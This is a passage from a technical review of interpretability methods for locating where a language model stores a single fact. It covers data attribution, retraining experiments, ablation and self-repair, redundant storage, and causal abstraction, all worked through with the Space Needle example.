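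The influential samples also affected more than one head. Samples that the researchers chose for a single induction head scored about ten times as high for induction heads as for most other heads, and adding or removing them changed the other induction heads too. So the method found data that affects a mechanism, wherever the model implements it. If a model stores two copies of the Space Needle fact, the same pages would presumably score highly for both.

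No one has validated the method for individual facts. Chen, Luo and Pan suggest how to apply it to a neuron in an MLP layer but report no such experiment. They also traced data in OLMo 2 models with one billion and seven billion weights, but there they could only inspect the top samples because retraining would have cost too much.

The two-matrix counterexample suggests that a validation might fail. In it, $W_1$ held all the model's information about the Space Needle and $W_2$ was zero. Both matrices read the same key and the model adds their outputs, so any document about the tower has the same gradient for $W_2$ as for $W_1$, and so does $f$. The influence through the two sites is therefore identical. This happens because the influence function measures how the answer would change if the site's weights changed, which is the property a successful edit exploits. Without other evidence, a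 high influence through layer 12 has a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

$W_1$ and $W_2$ differ in their training history. If $W_2$ was frozen while the model learned the fact, it did not change, whatever its gradient was. An influence score for a site is therefore stronger evidence when the experimenter can use checkpoints to confirm that the site's weights moved in the direction that training on the documents would move them. Other layers need the same check, because training on a Space Needle page sends some gradient to nearly all of them, including those that only relay the city.

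### Invented facts with known sources

Before asking which weights a fact's training documents changed, a researcher would want to know that attribution methods can find those documents. For a real fact, nobody knows which documents the model learned it from. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, described in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-weight model, on invented facts. In one task the model learns that a made-up function always returns a certain value, and in the other it learns made-up rules for sorting objects into queues. Nothing else in its training mentions these facts, so the documents for each fact must be the source of the model's answers about it.

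The researchers then varied one property of the data at a time. For a fact with 50 documents, recall is the share of those documents that a method ranks in its top 50. With 50 made-up functions, the recall of TRAK, a close relative of TrackStar, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and the other gradient methods stayed below 0.35. Adding documents that copied the test question's format but covered a different subject reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. On the sorting rules, no gradient method's recall exceeded 0.32.

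BM25, which only matches words, did well throughout. This is partly an artefact, since each made-up function has a unique name and each rule has its own vocabulary. Still, it shows that the text contained clues that the gradient methods missed.

Yu and colleagues traced the failure to two causes. First, a document's gradient averages over all its tokens, and only a few of those carry the fact. Secondly, the standard training loss gives least weight to just those tokens. If the model predicts a token with probability $p$, the gradient of the standard loss is

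$$\nabla L_{\text{standard}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

where the log-odds loss is $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose that a page says "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and the model predicts "Seattle" there with 99% confidence. The factor is then 0.01. For an unremarkable word elsewhere on the page that the model predicts with 20% confidence, it is 0.8. The better the model has learned the fact, the less the statement of it counts.

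They therefore replaced the standard gradient with the log-odds gradient and scored each document by only its top few tokens. In one setting with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents mixed in, the simplest gradient method had a recall of 0.01. Scoring only the top ten tokens raised recall to 0.30, using the log-odds gradient alone raised it to 0.35, and using both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, using both added between 35 and 72 percentage points on average.

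The factor $(1-p)$ is correct for predicting what one more training step would do now. It is misleading for estimating what earlier steps did, because the model presumably gave "Seattle" a much lower probability when it was first trained on such pages. The log-odds gradient may work better for this reason.

Part of the gain carried over to a separate benchmark of real facts, where the researchers removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. At the largest removal, the drop in accuracy grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK with the log-odds gradient, and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC with both changes. Choosing the top tokens mattered little here. All these models learned their facts in a brief fine-tuning run, and every answer was a single token. The Space Needle fact is probably a harder case, since far more than 50 documents cover it and the model is very confident in its answer.

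### Influential sentences in pretraining

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on facts that models learned in pretraining. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, one on 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text and one on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They considered only facts whose two names occurred together at least ten times in the data, which left 601 facts for the first model and 3,221 for the second. They counted a model as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first in all three wordings of the fact.

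They then retrained each model without the supporting text. For every fact that the full model knew, they removed the sentences containing both names, and those containing only one unless that name was very common. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 points for the first model (from 18.8% to 15.1%) and 3.2 points for the second (from 20.5% to 17.3%).

The net changes combine larger losses and gains. The second model lost 261 facts, roughly 40% of the 660 or so it had known (20.5% of 3,221). Since its net drop was only 3.2 points, it must have gained about 160 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute some gains to the removal of competing answers. Without text about Warsaw, for instance, the model could correctly pick Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Some of the losses and gains may also be noise, because the researchers trained each model only once. Even so, most of the facts that the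 full model knew survived the removal of their most obvious sources.

For the facts that did disappear, the researchers knew the right documents and could check whether influence functions found them. They ranked sentences by the contrast between their influence on the right answer and their influence on a wrong one. At best, 35% of the top ten sentences contained both names in the first model and 26% in the second. This is far better than chance in a search of five million sentences, but most of the top sentences did not contain both names.

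With K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the final correction, 66% of the top sentences in the Wikipedia model named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. Some of the single-name sentences were little more than a name, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Scaling every gradient to the same length keeps long documents from dominating the ranking, but it also gives a lot of weight to a lone name in a very short sentence.

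The single-name sentences may not be errors. They outnumber the sentences with both names many times over, and they may teach the model that "Seattle" is a likely answer to questions about cities. If so, part of the support for the answer has nothing to do with the Space Needle, and an experimenter should not expect to find that part in a site specific to the tower. These models were small, however, and the trend found with TrackStar suggests that larger models rely more on text that states the fact.

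### Retraining without the documents

Influence functions exist because retraining takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its attributions by retraining. But an experimenter studying one fact, rather than the influence of every document, can select the documents by other means and retrain once or a few times from a checkpoint instead of from scratch.

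Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, describe this procedure and apply it to OLMo 2 models with one and seven billion weights. They looked for facts that a model first got right at one checkpoint and kept getting right afterwards. They then went back to the previous checkpoint, replaced the relevant documents in the training data between the two checkpoints, and trained the model on that data again with everything else in its original order.

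Replacing the documents that mentioned both subject and object changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the data. The model then learned fewer of the facts, but its accuracy was still 30.7 to 66.5 points higher than it would have been if it had always given the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either one stopped the model from learning the facts at all, but this changed far more of the data, between 17% and 44% of the documents. Accuracy on all other facts hardly moved in either case, so the replacements didn't simply make the model worse overall. In the reverse experiment, moving documents with both names to an earlier part of training made the model learn many of the facts earlier, though not all.

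They also found that repeating the same training gave different results, which they attributed to how work is divided among GPUs, so they ran every version of this experiment five times. Such noise could easily change the result for a single fact, so one retrained model that no longer answers "Seattle" is not enough evidence.

Since Nadkarni and colleagues changed only one stretch of data, the model may have learned part of each fact from earlier text. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, had more control over what the model had read. They took a model trained only on English, removed 500 facts from a Persian corpus in several ways, and continued training the model on each version of the corpus. They tested it in Persian with five-option multiple-choice questions. The wrong answers were either random or hard, such as other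 large cities in the same country.

| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Accuracy, hard wrong answers | Accuracy, random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Persian text at all | – | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Full corpus | 0% | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Without sentences naming subject and object | 0.61% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Without sentences naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Without random sentences that name neither | 7.79% | 47.2% | 61.4% |

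Removing the sentences that named both subject and object eliminated only about a third of what the Persian text had contributed. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model learned the facts by combining sentences, as when one sentence names the landmark and the next gives the city "it" is in. Removing every sentence about the subject eliminated much more. In the control, shown in the last row, removing a similar amount of other text did no harm.

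The last two columns show how far loose associations can raise a score. With random wrong answers, the model scored 42.4% on subjects absent from its Persian training data. With harder wrong answers, it scored only 32.4%, because cues such as a Persian name that suggests an Iranian city were less helpful. Tacoma, Portland and Vancouver are therefore better wrong answers for a question about the Space Needle than Paris and Cairo.

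In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places and organizations throughout the training data with placeholders. Their models could recall almost no facts, even though 10 to 13% of the names slipped through. This fits the view that models learn facts from text that names the subjects of those facts. But the researchers also put placeholders in the test questions, so the models could hardly have used a name even if they had learned one.

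### When a fact survives removal

If an experimenter removes every document known to mention the Space Needle and retrains the model, it may still answer "Seattle" when asked where the tower is, for several possible reasons.

- *The search missed some sources*, perhaps because they are in another language. In the Persian experiment, a model that had never met a subject in Persian chose the right answer 39.9% of the time if it knew the fact in English and 24.4% if it did not.
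- *The model had already learned part of the fact* before the stretch of data that the experimenter changed.
- *The model infers the answer from other facts.* It may have read that the host city of the 1962 World's Fair was Seattle and that a tower with a flying-saucer top was built for the fair.
- *The model guesses*, because Seattle is a likely answer to this kind of question.

The first two explanations are compatible with the storage claim, because the model may well have stored the association after reading other text. Using a checkpoint from before the model could even recognize the answer helps exclude the second. If the model is guessing, its score should fall when the wrong answers are harder to rule out, and it should also answer "Seattle" for invented towers with similar names. Inference from related facts is more difficult to exclude. Researchers can remove those facts too, but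 each removal takes out more unrelated text.

The claim is weaker if the model could have inferred or guessed the fact. If it would answer "Seattle" without training on any text about the Space Needle, the weights that supply the city may be general ones, and removing them should damage many other answers. However, retraining a model without those documents shows only what *can* produce the answer when they are missing. The original model was trained on them and may have stored the fact directly, even though it could have guessed correctly.

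If the fact disappears, the documents were necessary, at least for that training run. This is strong evidence that the model wasn't guessing, but it doesn't favour layer 12 over any other layer, because the answer would have disappeared wherever the model stored the fact. Nadkarni et al. and Oji et al. measured only answers, so their experiments don't show where the fact is stored.

The retrained model is also well suited to weight grafting. Suppose two copies of a model start from the same early checkpoint and train on the same data in the same order, except that unrelated text replaces every passage on the Space Needle in the second copy's data. The first copy learns the fact and the second doesn't. They differ much less than two ordinary checkpoints do, since both have had the same amount of training and have learned nearly everything else alike. If copying the proposed part of layer 12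 from the first model into the second produces "Seattle", and copying equally large parts of other layers doesn't, the experiment links the documents to that part of layer 12, and that part to the answer. A third copy trained on the original data would show how much the weights differ through noise alone. Grafts from the third copy should also work, unless the two runs stored the fact in different places.

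## Removing and restoring the site, and searching for other copies

A successful graft shows that a part of layer 12 can supply "Seattle" to a model that lacks the fact. But the finished model may not depend on that part, because other weights may do the same job. To find out, an experimenter has to remove the part from the finished model, check whether the model still answers "Seattle", and then search the rest of the model for another source of the answer.

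### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A site is *necessary* for a fact if removing it lowers the model's score for that fact, *sufficient* if restoring its output brings the answer back when the subject is hidden from the model, and *specific* if neither operation has much effect on the model's answers about other facts.

1. Remove the site. Subtract the rank-one part from layer 12's matrix and put the test wordings to the model. (If the site is a group of neurons, setting their activations to zero has the same effect as setting their weights to zero.)
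2. Restore the site. Run the model on the normal prompt and save what the site adds to the residual stream. Then replace "Space Needle" with the same number of meaningless tokens, such as a row of x's, and run the model again with the saved output in place.
3. Repeat both operations on a set of control questions.

Elhelo and colleagues score the second test by its reconstruction rate:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy after restoring} - \text{accuracy with the subject hidden}}{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy with the subject hidden}}$$

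If accuracy is 90% normally, 10% with the name hidden and 70% after restoring, the rate is 60/80, or 75%.

The choice of control questions decides what the third test can rule out.

| Control question | What the site may be doing if it affects this too |
|---|---|
| Where is the Colosseum? | Handling questions about location |
| Where is Pike Place Market? | Promoting "Seattle" whatever the subject |
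| When did the Space Needle open? | Recognizing the tower's name |

The controls exclude questions that ask for the Space Needle's city in other formats, because if the site stores the whole fact, removing the site should damage those answers too.

The first test should use the score as well as the model's top answer, because a model can stop giving an answer without losing the information. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned facts one after another from repeated statements. When it could no longer answer any test questions about certain facts, those facts still kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained when the model learned them.

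### How the rest of the model compensates

Removing a true site may change the answer very little because other components compensate, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in *The Hydra Effect*, using 1,209 factual prompts and a model with seven billion weights. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on another prompt. When the layer was in the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70% of the loss in the answer's score. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more, and the rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's score but now lowered it less.

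These two responses have different implications for a storage claim, because an attention or MLP layer that takes over may have its own access to the fact, while one that merely stops lowering the answer's score needs no such access. Rushing and Nanda (2024) give an example of the second response in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. One component adds $x$ to the answer's score, and a later one reacts by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the first also removes the reaction, so the score falls by only $0.3x$, even though no other component can supply the answer.

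Rushing and Nanda also found that normalization can partly compensate for a removed component, even if no other component changes its output. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. Removing a component whose output points in the same direction as the rest makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that is left. In their experiments, this offset roughly 30% of an attention head's direct contribution on average, with wide variation. Setting activations to zero changes the stream's size the most, and for one head it could even raise the correct answer's score when that head had been increasing it. They recommend either replacing activations with something other than zero or holding the divisor at its normal value.

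Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair too noisy to have a single explanation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that it has one, at least in the cases they studied. They had four models judge whether factual statements were true or false, and in each model one or two "core" neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal activation, through a neutral midpoint, to the activation for the opposite kind of statement. Of 81 later components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had effects that changed reliably and almost linearly with the size of the step. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights, which already pushed against the core neurons before the intervention. These counts are weak evidence about models in general, because Ahmad and colleagues picked components whose weights favour or suppress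 words like "true" and "false". Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda had found for attention heads.

Their method suggests a way to separate the cases for the Space Needle. The experimenter can shrink the rank-one part to three quarters, a half, a quarter and then nothing, and plot what each later component contributes at each step. A straight line suggests a counterweight, whereas a component that contributes nothing until the site is nearly gone suggests a backup. A pure counterweight also cannot produce the answer by itself, so if the model still answers "Seattle" with the site completely removed, something else must be supporting that answer.

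Ordinary searches miss a backup that is idle in the intact model, because removing it changes nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a better search, which removes the main components first and then ranks the others by how much their own removal effect has grown. The paper tests the search on GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Earlier work had identified the attention heads that copy "Mary" and the backups that replace them. The search ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when the experimenters first removed a different set of components with a similar overall effect, so the growth was specific to the heads that the backups replace. This task involves copying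 a name from the prompt, and nobody has reported the same test for stored facts.

### Paths that skip layers

Hochman and colleagues looked for redundancy at the subject's tokens, which bears more directly on where a fact is stored. They used 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, all with one-token answers that the model got right.

*Lock* freezes the subject's vectors as they leave a chosen layer, so that every later layer receives the same vectors at the subject's positions. If the model still answers "Seattle", the later layers' updates at those positions were not essential to the answer.

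*Isolate* lets only a chosen set of layers process the subject. The first chosen layer receives the subject's starting vectors, and each later one receives the output of the previous chosen layer. The skipped layers receive vectors from a run on a different subject, such as the Colosseum. If the model still answers "Seattle", it can produce that answer without the skipped layers processing the subject.

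Hochman and colleagues used lock to find the earliest layer at which the subject was ready. They then built a path to that layer, skipping as many layers as possible at each step without losing the answer. To find alternatives, they repeated the search but let the path continue past that layer.

| | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer at which the subject is ready | 4.6 | 8.0 |
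| Average steps in the first path, counting the starting vectors | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average steps in the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average layer at which the alternative ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

For about a third of the prompts in each model, joining the start of one path to the end of the other made another working path. Path lengths hardly changed when Hochman and colleagues instead gave later positions the most recent vectors from the path, so the results did not come from feeding the skipped layers a wrong subject. The alternative paths did, however, end three to four layers deeper.

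Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store facts across several layers and with much redundancy, which they think may explain why tracing and editing point to different places. Their claim about storage goes further than the experiment supports. Some layers on a path may do work that every fact about the subject needs, such as joining "Space", "Need" and "le" into one name. They acknowledge that a layer can be on the path because it prepares the subject for a lookup or reshapes the result, so a path with six steps doesn't show that the fact is stored in six pieces.

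Finding two paths does not show that the model stores two copies of the fact. An alternative counted if it differed at all from the first path, so both could pass through the one layer that links the tower to Seattle. The alternatives used deeper layers on average, which makes separate copies plausible, but showing this for a particular fact would require two paths with no layer in common. The step-by-step search also finds only some of the possible paths, so the true number of alternatives is probably higher. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the alternatives may be left over from training and unused in normal runs.

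Lock is useful even to someone who doubts the larger conclusion, because it is an easy way to exclude a site. If the model still answers "Seattle" after the experimenter locks the tower's vectors as they leave layer 11, it doesn't need layer 12 at the tower's name. (Layer 12 could still act at the end of the prompt, which isn't locked.) If locking removes the answer, that is weaker evidence for the site. In 44.5% of Llama's prompts and 56% of Qwen's, the finished vectors alone did not restore the answer when all the earlier layers had received the wrong subject. Later tokens had evidently taken some information from the subject in those earlier layers, so a site can be necessary without being sufficient.

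### Does each question format have its own copy?

Elhelo and colleagues propose that models hold separate encodings of a fact for separate question formats. They support this with three experiments.

In the first, they followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, asking for each fact in six formats: completing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing from four options, picking the wrong one of two options, and judging a statement true or false. If every format drew on one store, a fact the model could retrieve in one format should also be retrievable in any other format it had mastered. In 47.9% of 1,031 testable fact-format pairs, the model could not retrieve the fact by the expected checkpoint. For a model with 32 billion weights, the figure was 50.3%. The smaller model's figure stayed near 50% under stricter and looser definitions of knowing a fact.

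A single store could produce many of these failures. Facts that the model could choose from a list, or judge, carried over to formats other than true-or-false only 3% to 42% of the time, compared with 40% to 90% for facts that it could produce unaided. One association that slowly grew stronger could produce this gap, as it could the gap between recognition and recall. Failures in the opposite direction are harder to explain this way. But a format counted as mastered once the model knew a quarter of the facts in it, so some of these failures may mean only that the model was still learning the format.

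They also tested whether each answer's log-probability was the sum of one number for the fact and one for the format. It was not, and effects specific to particular pairings of fact and format explained 23% of the variance in the finished model. This result is also compatible with a single store, if log-probability rises more steeply with the strength of the same association in some formats than in others.

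The second experiment looked for the weights. For each pair of fact and format, Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask, a list of neurons and attention heads to switch off. The training rewarded a mask for four things:

- the model loses the fact in the target format when the listed components are off;
- restoring those components brings the answer back when the subject is hidden;
- neither operation affects the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format;
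- the list is short.

The masks for one fact were trained in sequence, and none could use components that an earlier mask had taken. In the main example, the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, switching off a mask cut accuracy on its target by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. No other result in the table changed by more than 8%. Restoring a mask's components recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost by hiding the subject, but little for other pairs. Three larger models, two of them from another family, gave similar results. In the largest, with 27 billion weights, the cuts in accuracy ranged from 10% to 93%.

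The third experiment used the same masks while the model wrote out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought). On questions to Gemma-2-9B about which country a landmark is in, switching off a format's own mask cut accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. The most damaging mask from another format, chosen separately for each fact, cut accuracy by at most 8% on direct answers and by 11% to 31% on reasoned answers. The researchers infer that reasoning draws on several encodings, so it can work around the loss of one but can be harmed by the loss of any of them.

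That reading is plausible, since a model that reasons about a landmark will often state the fact outright before it picks an option. But a reasoned answer can be 200 tokens longer, and each extra token is another point where the damage could cause an error. Taking the worst of several masks also exaggerates the effect more when results are noisier, as they may well be for reasoned answers. Testing random masks of the same size in the same way would show how much of the 11% to 31% these two effects could explain.

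### Would the search find such masks anyway?

The evidence for separate encodings is mainly the masks, so it matters how likely an optimizer would be to find them if the fact had only one encoding. A model of this size has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and training searches for a subset that affects one format but not the others. Such a subset can exist without a second store, as a small example shows.

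Suppose that the model answers "Seattle" whenever the total support for it is above 3, and that three neurons contribute.

| | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 3 | 3 |
| Neuron B | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Neuron C | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 4 | 4 |
| Total without B | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Total without C | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Removing B destroys the answer to the open question but doesn't affect multiple choice, while removing C does the reverse. The two sites don't overlap, and each is necessary for its own format and specific to it. Yet A supplies most of the support in both formats, and a search that is penalized for affecting other formats will avoid it. In this example B would fail the restoration test, because 1.5 is not enough to produce "Seattle". The real masks passed that test, which makes them better evidence than B and C, but the optimizer could also pass it by adding up contributions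 from many neurons.

Searches for circuits, the subnetworks that carry out a task, can find several for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for small sets of connections that could do the Mary-and-John task with all other connections set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both got every sentence right but shared only 96 connections. That is 4.1% of all the connections in either set, about what would be expected by chance. The team later found twenty such sets for the task. Even for a tiny network computing "one or the other but not both", *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found four different logical formulas that matched the network's inner workings.

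Nearly disjoint sets of components can therefore do the same task, so finding such sets for two question formats need not mean that the model stores the fact twice. Some of these sets also seem not to be useful copies, because one does not take over when another is removed. Removing the first set cut accuracy to 46%, roughly what guessing between two names would give, even though 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections were essential, or the second set works only when the rest of the network is inactive.

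Elhelo and colleagues anticipated the concern that their search was simply powerful enough to find whatever they were looking for. They ran several controls, but others are missing.

| Control | Run? | Result, or what it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Test the masks on new wordings and new facts | Yes | The effects held, so the masks had not just fitted their training prompts |
| Train without barring components already taken | Yes | Masks for the same fact still shared only about 5% of their neurons |
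| Compare with random neurons from the same layers | Yes | Random sets shared 0.4% |
| Search the same format again without the first mask's components | No | Whether disjoint masks also turn up within one format |
| Treat two arbitrary groups of open questions as two "formats" | No | Whether the search creates the separation it reports |
| Train one mask for the fact in all formats | No | Whether a shared site exists as well |

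The second control is weaker than it looks because the training still penalized any effect on other formats, which pushes shared neurons out of the mask even without an explicit rule against them. Despite that penalty, the masks overlapped about twelve times as much as expected by chance, so there may be a shared core that the penalty steered the search away from.

The fourth control is the most important, and Elhelo and colleagues suggest it for future work. If a second search within open questions finds another good mask as easily as a search in a new format does, the separation has nothing to do with format. Without the result of that second search, we cannot estimate how often the search would succeed if the fact had one store, so we cannot calculate a likelihood ratio.

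They also argue that the masks cannot be part of a mechanism that merely reads out a shared store, because such a mechanism would be used for every fact in that format. This holds for a general readout. But a neuron that promotes "Paris" in answers to open questions, whatever the subject, would also go unnoticed in their data on capitals, because Paris is the answer for only one country. The Pike Place Market question is a check against this possibility.

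### Neurons for a name, neurons for a wording

A site can pass demanding versions of all three tests and still not hold the link from subject to object. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven models for "entity cells", single neurons that respond to one person, place or thing. For each of 200 well-known names, they picked the neuron that was most strongly and consistently active at the end of the name across varied prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six layers.

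To test necessity, the researchers multiplied a neuron's activation by a negative number. Multiplying the Barack Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced the model's measured recall about him to 12% of its original level, while its recall about Donald Trump stayed at 99.6%. By this kind of test, 131 of the 200 neurons had a substantial effect on their own subject without disrupting the model. Reversing a neuron is a stronger intervention than removing it, because reversal pushes the model away from the subject. To test sufficiency, they replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that position the average vector for all the entities, and then switched on one neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer under normal conditions, the right answer was among its five most probable tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on a different entity's neuron. The 63.3%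 figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best strength for each entity from a range that went up to 200 times normal.

The effect was much weaker in models from other families. The table shows how many neurons, out of 200, passed each test in those models.

| Model | Passed the necessity test | Of these, passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
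| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Even in Qwen2.5-7B, an entity cell is not the storage site of a single fact. A cell for the Space Needle would help the model recognize the tower, so losing it would affect recall of the opening date and height as well as the city. Yona and colleagues likewise describe these neurons as access points to knowledge spread over other circuits. Some may respond to only part of a name. In the published list, Troy and Helen of Troy share a neuron, as do Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, so the last word seems to matter, although the neuron for Paris stayed the same across several scripts.

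Earlier work had found the opposite problem, neurons tied to a single phrasing. Chen, Cao and colleagues applied three localization methods to several wordings of each fact in the study that led them to propose tying neurons to the query. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts had inconsistent neurons by all three methods, meaning few neurons turned up for more than one wording. When the researchers erased the neurons for one wording of such a fact, the effect carried over to other wordings only 4% of the time. Erasing the neurons for every wording at once raised that figure to 40% but roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

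These results are weaker evidence against a single site than they appear. Erasure worked on the original wording only about a third of the time, so the methods often failed to find neurons that mattered even for that wording. A list of the most active neurons also describes the key only crudely, because the key spreads over thousands of neurons. Two wordings can give the layer almost the same key, and use the same rank-one part of its matrix, even when their most active neurons differ.

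### A search routine

The following routine combines these methods for the Space Needle.

1. Choose wordings in several formats and set half aside for testing. Add the control questions, and estimate the score that a model could reach without knowing anything about the tower.
2. Remove the proposed site and record the score in every format. Do the same at the control sites.
3. Keep the site removed and look again. Rank the remaining parts by how much more their removal matters now than it did in the intact model, as in *Conditional Co-Ablation*.
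4. Take the best new candidate, restore the original site, and remove the candidate by itself. Then remove both together.
5. Graft the candidate's weights into a checkpoint that lacks the fact, to check that it is more than a relay or an amplifier.
6. Continue until the score reaches the no-knowledge level, or until each further removal hurts the control questions as much as it hurts the Space Needle.
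7. Start again from the best site for each of the other formats. Also search once for a single site that serves all formats and spares the controls.

The fourth step is informative because different arrangements would produce different losses. Suppose the score is 1 for the intact model and 0.5 for a model with no information about the tower.

| Arrangement of sites $S$ and $T$ | Loss without $S$ | Loss without $T$ | Loss without both |
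|---|---|---|---|
| Either can supply the city | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The model needs both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only $S$ matters | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first row, $T$ may be a working copy or an idle one. Measuring what $T$ adds to the residual stream in the intact model helps to distinguish them, because a working copy's output will already favour "Seattle". An idle copy is compatible with the claim that the model normally uses $S$, but not with the claim that $S$ is the only part of its size that holds the fact.

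A search this thorough will sometimes report copies that don't exist. The experimenter should therefore also run it on sham targets, such as a random half of the open questions treated as if it were a separate format. If the search reports two copies for a typical sham target, finding two for the Space Needle is very weak evidence that they exist. Finding no copies is convincing only if the search could have found them, which the experimenter can check by running the same routine, with the same budget, on a model known to have second copies.

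## Testing the site with causal abstraction

Removing a site can show that the model depends on it, but not whether the site supplies the city or only helps the model recognize the tower. An experimenter can tell these cases apart by writing down what the site is supposed to contribute, changing only that, and checking whether the model's answers to a range of questions change as predicted. Causal abstraction is the theory behind such tests.

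Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that we already know all the low-level causes of a network's behaviour, because we can read and alter every weight and activation, but we lack an account simple enough to understand. They compare the problem to studying the weather or an economy, where researchers group vast numbers of small variables into a few large ones. Roughly, a simple causal model is a faithful account of a network if changing a variable in the model has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

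### A causal model of two towers

A causal model for the Space Needle needs only a few variables. The subject determines a city and a year of opening, the city determines a country, and the answer is whichever of the three the question asks for. The experimenter aligns the city variable with part of the network, such as some directions in the residual stream just after layer 12, at the last token of the tower's name.

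An *interchange intervention* sets a variable to the value it takes on another input. The base prompt asks about the Space Needle, and the source prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower. In the causal model, we set the city to Paris and leave the subject and the year unchanged. In the network, we use activation patching to copy only the part aligned with the city from the source run into the base run.

| Question about the Space Needle | Normal answer | Prediction after swapping the city | Prediction after swapping everything about the tower |
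|---|---|---|---|
| Which city is it in? | Seattle | Paris | Paris |
| Which country is it in? | United States | France | France |
| When did it open? | 1962 | 1962 | 1889 |

Patching the whole activation would at best produce the results in the last column. The answer to the question about the year therefore shows whether a site carries the city or the tower's identity.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of these swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same answer. For $N$ pairs of a base prompt $b$ and a source prompt $s$,

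$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{causal model's answer after the swap} = \text{network's answer after the swap}\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. If the network answers "Paris", "France" and "1889", its IIA on the three questions is 2/3, and the wrong year means that the swapped part carries more than the city. "Paris", "United States" and "1962" also give 2/3, but for a different reason. In that case the network doesn't work out the country from the variable that we swapped, perhaps because it has a separate association between the tower and the country. A causal model in which the subject determines the country directly would fit better.

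*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that the causal model is an exact abstraction of the network if interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, and an approximate one if it is lower. This holds only for the swaps the experimenter tried, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory doesn't specify which ones to try. For example, copying everything about the Eiffel Tower would score 100% if every question asked for the city, and doing nothing would score 100% if every question asked for the year.

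### Distributed alignment search

The city may not have neurons of its own, so the experimenter needs a way to swap directions. Distributed alignment search (DAS) replaces the base activation with

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

where $P$ is a projection, a matrix that keeps the part of a vector lying along certain directions and discards the rest.

Take activations of only two numbers. Suppose that the network measures the city along the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, where 2 stands for Seattle and −3 for Paris, and the year along $(0.8, -0.6)$, where 1 stands for 1962 and 6 for 1889. The Space Needle's activation is then $(2, 1)$ and the Eiffel Tower's is $(3, -6)$. Swapping the city gives

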